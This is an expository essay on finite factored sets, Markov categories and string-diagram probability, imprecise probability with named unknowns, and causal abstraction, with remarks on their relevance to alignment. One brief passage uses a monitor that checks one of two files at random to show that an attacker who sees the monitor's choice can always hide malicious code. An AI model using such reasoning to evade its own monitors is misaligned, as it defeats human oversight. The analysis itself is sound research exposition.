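One of Garrabrant's examples is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he calls the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1.

A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover the set. It acts as a variable whose value is the part containing the true world. Colour, digit and grueness (whether the symbol is grue or bleen) each partition the four symbols into two parts.

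A factorisation is a set of partitions, each with more than one part, such that if you choose one part from each partition, the chosen parts share exactly one element. Colour and digit form a factorisation, because "blue" and "0" pick out one symbol. Colour and grueness also form one, since the only symbol that is both green and grue is the green 0. So do digit and grueness. The fourth and last factorisation contains only the partition into four single symbols. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations.

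The history of a partition X is the smallest set of factors whose values are enough to work out X. The histories in the four-symbol example depend on the factorisation:

| Factors | History of colour | History of digit | History of grueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour, digit | colour | digit | colour, digit |
| colour, grueness | colour | colour, grueness | grueness |
| digit, grueness | digit, grueness | digit | grueness |
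| the symbol itself | the symbol | the symbol | the symbol |

Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor. In the first row, colour and digit are orthogonal, and both are strictly before grueness. In the second row, colour is strictly before digit. The four symbols alone give no reason to prefer any row, so evidence for one must come from data.

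"Before" in this sense is weaker than "causes". If someone rolls three dice, the total of the first two is before the total of all three, even if nobody works out the first total. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) interprets "X is before Y" to mean that anyone who learns the factors one at a time, in any order, will know X no later than Y.

Conditioning complicates the definition of history. Suppose we learn that the symbol is bleen, so that only the blue 0 and the green 1 remain. We can now infer the digit from the colour and the colour from the digit, which we couldn't do before. The history of X given an event E is therefore the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements. Within E, the values of these factors must be enough to work out X, and E must split into one condition on these factors and a separate condition on the remaining factors. "Bleen"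 does not split into a condition on colour and a condition on digit, so the history of colour given "bleen" contains both factors.

X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every part z of Z, the histories of X and Y given z have no factor in common. In the first row of the table, colour and digit are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given grueness. Similarly, rain and the sprinkler are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given the state of the lawn.

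### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution on a factored set must make the factors independent, so the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets states that partitions X and Y are orthogonal given a partition Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every such distribution. The theorem has the same form as the one about d-separation, but it applies to every partition of the set, including partitions that are functions of one another.

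Garrabrant proves it with polynomials. Let b and g stand for blue and green, and m and n for the digits 0 and 1. Each event becomes a sum with one term for each symbol in it, so "blue" becomes bm + bn = b(m + n), and the whole set becomes (b + g)(m + n). Independence of "blue" and "digit 0" requires that

(whole set) × (blue 0) = (blue) × (digit 0),

which becomes (b + g)(m + n)·bm = b(m + n)·m(b + g). The two sides are the same polynomial, so the equation holds whatever the probabilities are.

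For "blue" and "bleen", the corresponding equation is (b + g)(m + n)·bm = b(m + n)·(bm + gn). Cancelling the common terms leaves gm = gn, which holds only when the two digits are equally likely (unless green is impossible). So colour and grueness can be independent by coincidence, but they are not orthogonal. Garrabrant proves the general theorem, that variables independent in every distribution have disjoint histories, using the fact that polynomials factor uniquely, much as whole numbers factor into primes.

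Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with two fair coins. The result of the first coin is independent of whether the two coins match. If the second coin instead has a 51% chance of heads, the first coin is no longer independent of whether they match, but the two coins are still independent of each other. They call independence structural if it survives such changes.

### Inferring time from two variables

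Suppose we observe two binary variables with these frequencies:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

X and Y are dependent, because if they were independent, the first cell would be 10% × 82% = 8.2% instead of 1%. Given only X and Y, Pearl's method cannot determine which comes first.

Now let Z be X XOR Y, which is 0 when X and Y are equal and 1 when they differ. Z is 0 in 1% + 9% = 10% of cases. X and Z are both 0 in 1% of cases, which is 10% × 10%. The other three combinations have frequencies of 9%, 9% and 81%, which are also the products of the separate frequencies, so X is independent of Z.

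If we take this independence to be structural, X must be strictly before Y, meaning that the history of X, written H(X), is strictly contained in H(Y). Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). Since X and Z are orthogonal, no factor in H(X) is in H(Z), so H(X) lies inside H(Y). The same argument with X and Z exchanged shows that H(Z) also lies inside H(Y). Z is not constant, so H(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so H(Y) is strictly larger than H(X).

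We would get these frequencies if the symbol were blue with probability 10% and, independently, 0 with probability 10%. X is then the colour, Z is the digit and Y is the grueness. Garrabrant thinks the result is about concepts as well as time. It gives a formal sense in which colour and digit are primitive and grueness is derived from them.

The argument also allows for unobserved structure. Garrabrant looks for a model rather than a factorisation of the observed worlds themselves. A model is a factored set together with a function from its elements to the observed worlds, so several elements may look the same to the observer. He concludes that X is before Y only if this holds in every model with the required orthogonality relations.

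If there are no hidden causes, Pearl's method also directs arrows from X and Z into Y when it is given all three variables. This is because X and Z are independent and each is dependent on Y, as with rain, the sprinkler and the lawn. The gain in this example comes from treating X XOR Y as a variable worth testing, which a researcher who starts with only X and Y would not normally do.

Garrabrant's second example has three bits, X, Y and W. In ordinary causal inference, if X and W are dependent but become independent given Y, three graphs fit equally well: a chain from X through Y to W, a chain the other way, and a graph where Y causes both. Garrabrant adds that X XOR Y is independent of X, and that it is dependent on W but becomes independent of W given Y. If Y also doesn't fully determine W, he can prove that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before W.

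### Coincidences, finite data and the size of the search

The two-variable conclusion depends on ruling out a coincidence. Suppose that Y comes first and equals 1 with probability 18%. X then equals 1 with probability 1/2 if Y is 1, and with probability 81/82 if Y is 0. This process produces exactly the frequencies in the table. Garrabrant's method rules out this explanation because a small change to any of the three probabilities would normally destroy the independence of X and X XOR Y.

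Garrabrant and colleagues give a mathematical reason for doing so. If an independence holds throughout even a small region of the possible distributions on a factored set, it is structural, so non-structural independences occur only for exceptional distributions. Pearl's method assumes faithfulness for the same purpose.

But exceptional values are common where people choose the probabilities. The same authors describe encrypting a message by combining it with random bits using XOR. Suppose the message is one bit that is usually 0 and the key is a fair random bit. The message is independent of the key and of the encrypted bit. The key and the encrypted bit are dependent, and their XOR is the message. The two-variable argument then implies that the key and the encrypted bit are each strictly before the other, which is impossible, so no factored set fits all the independences in the data. The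 same contradiction arises whenever someone splits two correlated quantities at their medians, since each resulting variable is then 0 half the time.

Garrabrant acknowledges a version of this problem. When four worlds are equally likely, the three ways of dividing them into two pairs are pairwise independent, but any two determine the third. Factored sets have no reasonable way to represent this. He wanted to infer causal order among mathematical statements from the probabilities assigned by logical induction, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016. He expects this four-world uniform distribution to appear there many times, at least approximately, and calls it a major obstacle.

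Finite data make it harder to infer an order. Suppose the true frequencies are 1%, 9%, 80% and 10% instead of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. X and X XOR Y are now slightly dependent. In 1,000 observations, we would expect both to be 0 about 10 times, compared with about 11 if they were independent. No test could reliably detect this difference, so a researcher could infer an order from an independence that does not exist. Methods based on causal graphs also have to judge independence from samples, but factored sets require many more judgments because every partition counts as a variable. Three bits have eight possible combinations, which can be partitioned in 4,140 ways.

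The search for a model grows quickly too. A set of eight elements has 1,681 factorisations, and a set of 16, which can represent only four bits, has 181,880,899,201. Models may also contain hidden structure, so they can be larger than the set of observed worlds, and Garrabrant knows of no limit on how large a model one has to consider. Without such a limit, searching through models can refute a temporal claim but never establish one. He does not know whether any algorithm can always decide if a temporal claim follows from a given set of orthogonality relations, let alone do so quickly.

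The theory also requires finite sets. Garrabrant conjectures that the fundamental theorem extends to finitely many factors that may each have infinitely many values, but he does not expect it to hold with infinitely many factors. The problem appears with an infinite sequence of independent coins, each with its own bias. "All heads" and "all tails" both depend on every coin, so they should not be orthogonal. But for "all heads" to have positive probability, the biases must approach certainty of heads, which gives "all tails" probability zero. At least one of the two events therefore always has probability zero, which makes them independent in every distribution. This limit matters to Garrabrant because he hopes to use factored sets to describe continuous time and physics.

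### Agents, observations and counterfactuals

Temporal inference was only part of Garrabrant's purpose. A 2021 interview on the alignment podcast AXRP introduces the work with the example of a chess player whose guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which then influences the opponent's. The effects of a decision seem to come before the decision as well as after it. Garrabrant suggests separating the agent's model of the effects from the effects. The model is a coarser version of the later state of the world, so it can come before the decision while the effects come after it. He presents this as a possible use of the theory, not a result.

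Finite factored sets are closely related to Cartesian frames. A frame is in effect a model with two factors, the agent's options and the environment's, except that the factored set does not record which factor is the agent. When one agent is a member of a team, the corresponding model has three factors, for the member, the rest of the team and the environment. Garrabrant thinks factored sets keep many of the benefits of frames and also capture a meaningful notion of time, which he says frames mostly fail to do.

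He also gives a new definition of observation. Let A be a partition whose parts are the agent's options, and let W represent everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event E if A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and orthogonal to W given that E does not happen. The agent can then safely assume that E happens, because its choice cannot affect E and, if E does not happen, makes no difference to anything it cares about.

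The agent with the umbrella, for example, has a policy with two parts, what to do in rain and what to do in sun. When it is sunny, the rain policy has no effect on the world, so the part of the agent that chooses the rain policy observes rain. This matches the earlier frame account, in which the agent plays one game in rain and another in sun.

Two puzzles from decision theory show why both conditions are needed. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor decides whether to fill a see-through box based on what it expects the agent to do. The agent's choice is not orthogonal to the contents, so the agent does not observe them in Garrabrant's sense, even though it can see into the box. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. After heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have handed over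 the money after tails. An agent that sees tails does not observe tails in this sense, because its choice also affects whether it gets paid after heads. As with frames, the definition covers what the agent may assume but not whether it should pay.

Factored sets also suggest why some counterfactuals are unclear. With colour and digit as the factors, "what if this blue 0 had been green?" has one answer, the green 0. "What if it had been grue?" has two, because changing either the colour or the digit would make it grue. Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if its value fixes the value of every factor in its history. Colour is therefore counterfactable, but grueness isn't, because its history contains both factors and its value fixes neither.

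### Factored space models and later work

The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues restates the theory for researchers who already use causal graphs. Matthias Mayer reformulated the 2021 ideas and found a more elegant proof of the main theorem. Magdalena Wache worked out how the theory relates to graphs and wrote most of the paper.

Its main argument concerns levels of description. Suppose a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas with some random error. The energies of the particles determine the temperature. Once we know the temperature, knowing the energies doesn't help us predict the reading, and once we know the energies, knowing the temperature doesn't help either. If both of these independences came from d-separation in a causal graph, the reading would also be independent of the energies and temperature taken together. But the reading depends on the temperature, so no causal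 graph can have exactly the right independences. Structural independence avoids this problem because the first two independences don't imply the third.

The paper also shows how to turn any causal graph into a factored space. If the graph has one binary variable X that causes another, Y, the space has three factors: the value of X, the value Y would take if X were 0, and the value Y would take if X were 1. X depends on the first factor, while Y depends on all three. For variables in the original graph, structural independence agrees with d-separation, and "strictly before" agrees with being an ancestor. The theorem about d-separation is then a special case of the theorem about factored spaces.

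The main text of *Factored Space Models* gives no algorithm for finding a factored space from data and reports no test on real data. The paper mentions neural network interpretability as a possible application but does not develop it. Another paper in this line of work, *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), lists *Factored Space Models* as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*.

Most follow-up work has come from people close to the alignment community. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page lists an illustrated introduction by Wache, a reformulation by Mayer and several other posts. Thomas Kehrenberg tried the formalism on standard examples from Pearl's work in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, because he found "little secondary literature". He warned that his examples don't use the theory's more exciting properties.

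Finite factored sets may have had limited uptake partly because researchers in causal inference already had methods for two variables. Garrabrant and colleagues cite work by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that infers causal structure from independences between functions of two binary variables. Other methods, for real-valued variables, test whether the error left after predicting Y from X is independent of X. X XOR Y is the equivalent of this error for bits. Finite factored sets add a general theory that covers any number of discrete variables and all functions of them. To persuade researchers to switch, someone would probably need to show that the theory finds a correct causal order in real data where existing methods fail.

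### Are factored sets category theory?

Finite factored sets are mostly not category theory. Garrabrant gave his talk *Finite Factored Sets* to category theorists at the Topos Institute, and his slides describe the opening part as a "short, pure math, combinatorics talk". He said during the talk that he might have given a category theory talk if he were better, but that his training was in combinatorics. arXiv classifies the 2021 paper on finite factored sets under artificial intelligence and *Cartesian Frames* under category theory.

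Subject labels are weak evidence, but the proofs also suggest that finite factored sets are not category theory. To show that every partition has a smallest history, Garrabrant builds new elements by taking some factor values from one element and the rest from another. The proof of the fundamental theorem uses the unique factorisation of polynomials. Neither proof uses a functor, a natural transformation or a known theorem of category theory.

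Categorical thinking does appear in the definition of a factorisation. A factorisation presents a set as a product of partitions, much as a partition presents it as a disjoint union of subsets. Garrabrant points out that the two definitions are dual, related by exchanging coproducts for products and reversing a function. This duality led him to a natural object that combinatorialists seem to have overlooked. The sequence counting the factorisations of a set of each size was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences until he added it in April 2021.

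One can translate more of the theory into categorical terms. In the category of finite sets, a partition of S corresponds to a function from S onto its set of parts, and a factorisation is a collection of these functions that makes S a categorical product. But translating the results afterwards would not show that category theory was needed to find or prove them. The translation might still be useful if it extended the results to new settings. Category theorists have proved the d-separation criterion in Markov categories, so a similar treatment of factored sets may be possible.

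So the fundamental theorem should not count as a contribution of category theory to alignment. At most, the duality in the definition of factored sets and their link to Cartesian frames add a little evidence that category theory is useful as a language. Factored sets also weaken the claim that agent foundations needs category theory. Garrabrant worked on related questions with Cartesian frames and factored sets within about a year, and he got a better account of time and a harder theorem from factored sets, which use less category theory.

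## What does categorical probability add to ordinary probability?

Garrabrant proved the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets with polynomials, while mathematicians working in categorical probability prove theorems about independence with string diagrams. They treat random processes as the arrows of a category and derive facts about probability from how those arrows combine. Probability usually rests on measure theory, which assigns sizes to sets of outcomes. In *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, Fritz (2019) compares working directly in measure theory to programming in machine code, and offers a short list of algebraic axioms as the higher-level language.

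### Copying and discarding

The axioms describe Markov categories, Fritz's name for structures that Peter Golubtsov, Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs had studied before him. A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category in which every object X has an arrow that copies it and an arrow that discards it. Copying X and discarding one copy changes nothing, and neither does swapping the two copies. Copying either of the two copies again gives the same three copies. Running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. In ordinary probability, this last law holds because the probabilities of a process's possible outputs add up to 1.

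In the simplest example the objects are finite sets. An arrow f from X to Y gives, for each x in X, a probability f(y|x) for each y in Y. If g is an arrow from Y to Z, the composite adds up the ways of getting from x to z:

(g∘f)(z|x) = Σ_y g(z|y)·f(y|x).

Suppose a thermometer reads "low" with probability 0.9 in a cold room and 0.2 in a warm one. An unreliable heater switches on with probability 0.95 when the reading is low and 0.1 when it is high. In a cold room, the heater switches on with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. In a warm room, the probability is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. This calculation is matrix multiplication, with f and g as tables of probabilities.

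Copying also separates random processes from deterministic ones. Tossing a coin and copying the result always gives two matching results, while tossing two coins gives matching results only half the time. A process is deterministic if copying its output is the same as copying its input and running the process on each copy. Placing two objects side by side does not give their categorical product here, because the universal property of a product would require the two separate distributions to determine a unique joint distribution. In both coin examples, each result is heads half the time, but the joint distributions differ.

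A distribution is an arrow with no input. Fritz defines conditional independence by the shape of such an arrow:

```
             ┌────[ f ]──── X
             │
[ φ ]────────●───────────── W
             │
             └────[ g ]──── Y
```

X and Y are independent given W if one can build the joint distribution of all three by drawing W from φ, copying it, and producing X from one copy and Y from the other. For finite sets this means P(x, w, y) = φ(w)·f(x|w)·g(y|w). In the earlier example of two thermometers in one room, W is the room's temperature and X and Y are the readings.

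The definition uses only boxes, copies and wires, so it also applies without numerical probabilities. In one of Fritz's examples, an arrow records only which outputs are possible for each input. The composition formula still works if every entry is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 1. Other Markov categories cover continuous quantities, Gaussian noise, and processes that unfold over time.

### Old theorems, new settings

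Fritz tested the axioms on the theory of sufficient statistics. A statistic is a summary of data, and it is sufficient if the data carry no further information about the unknown parameter. For n tosses of a coin with unknown bias q, the number of heads k is sufficient, because every sequence with k heads has the same probability, q^k(1−q)^(n−k). The Fisher–Neyman theorem characterises sufficient statistics by factorising the probability of the data in a similar way. By Basu's theorem, a complete sufficient statistic (roughly, one with no redundancy) is independent of any statistic whose distribution does not depend on the parameter. By Bahadur's theorem, if a minimal sufficient statistic exists, every complete sufficient statistic is minimal.

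Statisticians already knew all three theorems. Fritz proved versions that hold in any Markov category with suitable extra properties, so one proof covers many kinds of probability. He claims only that his version of the Fisher–Neyman theorem seems closely related to the original, though it gives the usual factorisation for finite sets. It needs an axiom he calls positivity, which fails if negative probabilities are allowed, so the proof shows which feature of ordinary probability the theorem relies on. Fritz also solved an open problem about Bayesian inversion, but Clerc and colleagues had already posed it in categorical terms.

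De Finetti's theorem concerns an infinite sequence of observations whose joint probabilities don't depend on their order. Any such sequence of coin tosses behaves as if somebody had drawn a bias q at random and then tossed a coin with that bias independently each time. The sequence has to be infinite. For example, if we draw both balls from an urn containing one red and one blue ball, the order makes no difference to the probabilities, but the colours never match. Two independent draws with the same unknown chance q of red would match with probability q² + (1−q)², which is at least 1/2.

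In *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2021), Fritz, Gonda and Perrone gave a new proof of the theorem using string diagrams. They assumed that the category allows conditional probabilities, distributions over distributions, and infinite sequences. Their result also covers processes with an input, a version they believed nobody had published before. They thought other Markov categories probably met their assumptions, which would give new theorems, but they didn't know of any examples. They also hoped the method would eventually prove results too complex for measure theory. Later work on the theorem includes *Interpreting De Finetti's theorem in the Category of Integrable Cones* (2026).

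Causal graphs benefit more visibly from the change of notation. Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, replace the rules about blocked paths and colliders with a test of whether a diagram falls apart. Here is the earlier example in which rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn:

```
[ r ]────●──────────────── rain
         └────┐
            [ w ]───────── lawn
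         ┌────┘
[ s ]────●──────────────── sprinkler
```

We check whether rain and the sprinkler are independent by discarding the lawn. Box w then disappears by the discard law, and nothing connects the other two wires. We check whether they are independent given the lawn by keeping the box and removing only the lawn's wire. The box still connects rain to the sprinkler, so they fail the test. The special rule for colliders therefore follows from the discard law. In the thermometer diagram, removing the wire for W separates the readings, as it should.

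Fritz and Klingler prove that their test agrees with ordinary d-separation on causal graphs. They also prove that a distribution fits a diagram exactly when it has all the conditional independences that the test finds. Earlier authors had proved this for graphs with discrete variables and with many kinds of continuous ones. The categorical proof covers these cases together and extends to mechanisms that specify only which outcomes are possible. It also covers mechanisms with several outputs and repeated copies of a mechanism, though Fritz and Klingler acknowledge that graphs can express these too, with workarounds. They generalise in a different direction from Garrabrant, who used only finite sets but allowed every function of the variables.

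The remaining case concerns interventions. *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) keeps the diagram separate from the probabilities and uses a functor to assign a table of probabilities to each box. An intervention is another functor, which edits the diagram by cutting a variable off from its causes.

They illustrate this with smoking and cancer, where a common cause affects both. A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the cut matters. Suppose half of all people carry a gene, and 80% of carriers smoke but only 20% of non-carriers do. Whether or not they smoke, carriers get cancer with probability 0.3 and non-carriers with probability 0.1. The cancer rate is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 26% among smokers and 14% among non-smokers. If we cut the wire from the gene to smoking, the rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 20% whether we make everyone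 smoke or make everyone stop.

Pearl had already worked out how to reason about such interventions. Jacobs and colleagues add a new formulation and simple sufficient conditions for calculating an intervention's effect. These conditions cover many situations in the existing literature. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) develops a generic version of Pearl's rules for interventions in Markov categories.

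### A coin and an adversary

All of these results assume either known probabilities or none at all, but some problems mix the two. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Uncertainty that no single probability describes is called Knightian uncertainty, and an opponent's choice is a common source of it. Imprecise probability represents it with a convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members.

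Suppose a fair coin is tossed and an adversary chooses a bit, heads or tails. If the adversary chooses before the toss, picking heads with some unknown probability q, the chance that the bit matches the coin is q/2 + (1−q)/2 = 1/2 for every q. If the adversary chooses after seeing the coin, the chance of a match can be anything from 0 to 1, because they can match it always, never, or some of the time.

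The same numbers apply to a monitor that checks one of two files at random while an attacker hides malicious code in one of them. If the attacker has to choose a file first, the monitor finds the code half the time. An attacker who sees which file the monitor will check can always hide the code in the other one.

This conflicts with the string-diagram law that boxes on separate wires can slide past each other. The toss doesn't use the adversary's bit as an input, and the bit is described without reference to the toss, so their order shouldn't matter. The usual way of composing sets of distributions breaks this law because it lets the adversary choose separately for each earlier outcome. The result is 1/2 when the bit comes first and the full range from 0 to 1 when the coin comes first.

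Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show that the problem goes deeper than one badly designed rule. Their derivation, applied to the coin, starts with the adversary choosing a bit x before the toss. After heads there is a match if x is heads, and after tails there is a match if x is tails. We then rewrite the description in five steps:

1. Put the toss before the choice of x, since neither refers to the other.
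2. Move the choice of x into both branches, one for heads and one for tails.
3. In the tails branch, rename x as y.
4. Add an unused choice of y to the heads branch and an unused choice of x to the tails branch.
5. Move both choices back to the beginning.

Each step follows a standard rule for rearranging simple programs. But the final description has two unknown bits, one for each result of the toss, so the chance of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. In any theory where all of these rules hold, the two situations count as the same.

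An older argument makes the conflict even starker. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between t and u, and t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between them. Suppose that it doesn't matter which option we list first, and that choosing between two identical options does nothing. Then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

The middle step swaps the order of the coin toss and the unknown choice. This makes an adversary's choice the same as a fair coin toss, which is absurd.

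### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton's solution is to name every unknown choice. In the derivation, x has a name, say a. Renaming the variable x as y in step 3 does not change this name, so both branches still use the same unknown bit and the chance of a match remains 1/2. To describe an adversary who sees the coin, we use two names, a for the bit after heads and b for the bit after tails:

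| a, used after heads | b, used after tails | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| heads | tails | 1 |
| heads | heads | 1/2 |
| tails | tails | 1/2 |
| tails | heads | 0 |

Mixtures of these rows give every chance from 0 to 1. With only one name, a and b must be equal, which leaves the two middle rows. We can now write the coin and the adversary's bit in either order, because the names carry the information that the order did before.

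Formally, a process with a set of names is a function that gives a distribution over outcomes for each way of setting those names. Liell-Cock and Staton organise these processes into a *graded* Markov category, in which each arrow has a label, or grade, recording its unknowns. Composing two arrows combines their grades and keeps their unknowns separate. Running the same process twice with independent unknowns requires renaming one set.

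They prove two main theorems about this system. One compares it with the usual way of composing sets of distributions and shows that the new bounds always lie within the old ones, as 1/2 lies within the range from 0 to 1. But narrower bounds are an improvement only if the names are right, which depends on what an attacker can see, and the mathematics can't determine that. If the attacker can see the monitor's random draw but the model uses one name, the model will give a 50% detection rate for a monitor that might find nothing.

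The other theorem shows that the names are necessary. We cannot treat any more processes as equal without either giving up one of the rules for composition or equating different sets of distributions. In the proof, a fair coin determines whether to run a process or reveal how its unknowns were set. The whole process can be reconstructed from the resulting set of distributions, so different processes always give different sets in this test.

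Category theory wasn't needed to find the difference between 1/2 and the full range. Anyone can calculate it, and game theorists routinely specify what each player knows before moving. Names weren't new either. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that probabilistic programming languages often name random choices. We can also state the solution without categories, as keeping the table that assigns a distribution to each setting of the unknowns instead of only the set of distributions it contains. Statisticians would recognise the table as a model with unknown parameters.

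Category theory was more useful for finding out what a solution could look like. The rules in the derivation are exactly those of a Markov category with well-behaved "if" statements. By stating these rules together, Liell-Cock and Staton could show that no theory with unnamed choices can satisfy them and still distinguish the two adversaries. They also showed that named choices do satisfy the rules and that no coarser version of their theory would work. This is better evidence for category theory than the new proofs of old theorems, because it resolved a conflict in existing methods. However, it solved a narrow problem, which was how to combine random and unknown choices so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which we write them.

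### A working language

The 2024 paper left open how to calculate with such programs. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, answer this for finite problems with a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. A program's type lists its unknowns, and the compiler rejects a program that combines two parts using the same name for an unknown, so a programmer can't accidentally link two unknowns that should be separate.

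The library converts each program into a binary decision diagram, a compact record of which combinations of yes-or-no choices lead to each outcome. Existing probabilistic languages do the same for ordinary coin tosses. The library represents an unknown choice as a variable whose probability is left blank. To find exact bounds, it tries every combination of 0s and 1s in the blanks and calculates the ordinary probability each time.

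One example is a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot reaches the goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. Another example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens a losing door that the contestant didn't pick and offers a switch. If the contestant's first choice was right, the host can open either of the other two doors, and textbooks usually assume that he picks one at random. The library leaves his preference unknown and still computes that switching wins with probability exactly 2/3.

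With k unknowns, there are 2^k combinations to check for exact bounds, and probably no method can avoid this kind of growth in general. The library also offers a much faster method that calculates with whole intervals. Its bounds always contain the true ones, but it can treat an unknown shared by two branches as two separate unknowns. For the coin and an adversary who commits first, it would give the range from 0 to 1 instead of 1/2, which is the ambiguity that the names removed. A third method searches step by step for the best or worst case, but it can stop at a wrong answer.

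Liell-Cock and Staton cite two other projects on the same problem. A 2025 study by Ralph Sarkis and Fabio Zanasi treats the named choices with string diagrams. noDice, a 2026 extension of an existing probabilistic language, has state-of-the-art algorithms but does not name its unknown choices, so swapping the order of two steps can change the result.

None of these theorems is about agents. The robot example comes closest, but its program evaluates a fixed course of action rather than choosing one. The theorems connect to alignment mainly through people and possible applications. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme helped fund both papers on imprecise probability. In the first, Liell-Cock and Staton thank Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that reason with sets of distributions instead of a single one. They also cite a 2023 paper by Elena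 Di Lavore and Mario Román that uses a relative of Markov categories to study evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

The 2024 theory lacks two things that an agent would need to act and learn over a long period. It has no loops, so each program makes a fixed number of unknown choices. It also allows only one draw from each unknown urn, so an agent could not estimate an urn's contents by drawing from it repeatedly.

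## When is one model an abstraction of another?

Markov categories can also relate two models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse. For example, a physicist may describe a gas by its temperature instead of tracking its molecules, and an interpretability researcher, who studies what a neural network computes, may describe thousands of neurons as a short algorithm. Causal abstraction studies when the coarse model still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

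### The commuting square

Let Q_L be the process that turns a setting of the detailed variables into a detailed outcome, and let Q_H be the corresponding process for the coarse model. The map τ_in summarises detailed settings as coarse ones, and τ_out does the same for outcomes.

```
coarse setting ──────[ Q_H ]─────▶ coarse outcome
      ▲                                  ▲
    τ_in                               τ_out
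      │                                  │
detailed setting ────[ Q_L ]─────▶ detailed outcome
```

The coarse model is faithful if both routes from the bottom left to the top right give the same result:

τ_out ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_in.

For a coarse model to be an abstraction of a detailed one, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model. Category theorists call this condition a commuting square. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats it as the fundamental rule of abstraction.

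They illustrate it with an example from earlier work. A campaign can run two advertisements before 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each voter and one for the total number of yes votes. The coarse model records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and whether the petition passes. Suppose we force exactly 20 members of the first group to vote yes. Both models then give the same result for the petition, whichever 20 people we pick, because only the total number of yes votes affects it.

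### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol lacks this property. It combines two types, LDL and HDL, which have different effects on heart disease. Suppose each type is either normal (0) or high (1), the total is their sum, and setting them gives these invented risks of disease:

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20% |

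Here τ_in adds the two types together, so it turns both middle rows into "set the total to 1". The coarse model gives one risk for that setting, but the square commutes only if that risk is both 40% and 10%. A prediction of 25% is off by 15 percentage points in both cases, and any other prediction is further off in one of them.

Two clinical trials could therefore both raise total cholesterol from 0 to 1 and get opposite results, because a diet that raises LDL would double the risk of disease and one that raises HDL would halve it.

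### A category of causal models

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, define a category in which the square may fail by a measurable amount. An object is a causal graph with finitely many variables, each with a finite set of values and a mechanism, which may be random. An arrow from a detailed model to a coarse one has three parts:

- a map that assigns every detailed variable to a coarse one, leaving no coarse variable empty
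- a measurement function, f^m, that computes each coarse variable from its detailed variables
- an intervention kernel, f^i, that gives the probability of each way of carrying out a coarse intervention in the detailed model.

This version of the square starts from a coarse intervention. I_H and I_L give the results of interventions in the coarse and detailed models, and the error measures how far I_H is from f^m ∘ I_L ∘ f^i.

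The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin decides which of two distributions to sample from, the divergence is the average amount, in bits, that someone learns about the coin toss by seeing only the sampled value. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value. An abstraction's error is the largest distance over every choice of coarse variables to intervene on and values to give them.

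The distance between a 40% and a 10% risk of disease is 0.30. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so any single prediction must be at least 0.15 from one of the two. A prediction of 25% is 0.14 from the LDL result and 0.17 from the HDL result.

The error also depends on the intervention kernel. Suppose four in five people with a total cholesterol of 1 have high LDL, the rest have high HDL, and no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and disease. The disease risk in this group is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, so a coarse model fitted to the population predicts 34%. If doctors use only diets that raise HDL, the true risk is 10% and the error is 0.25. If their diets raise LDL in four out of five cases, the true risk is 34% and the error is zero.

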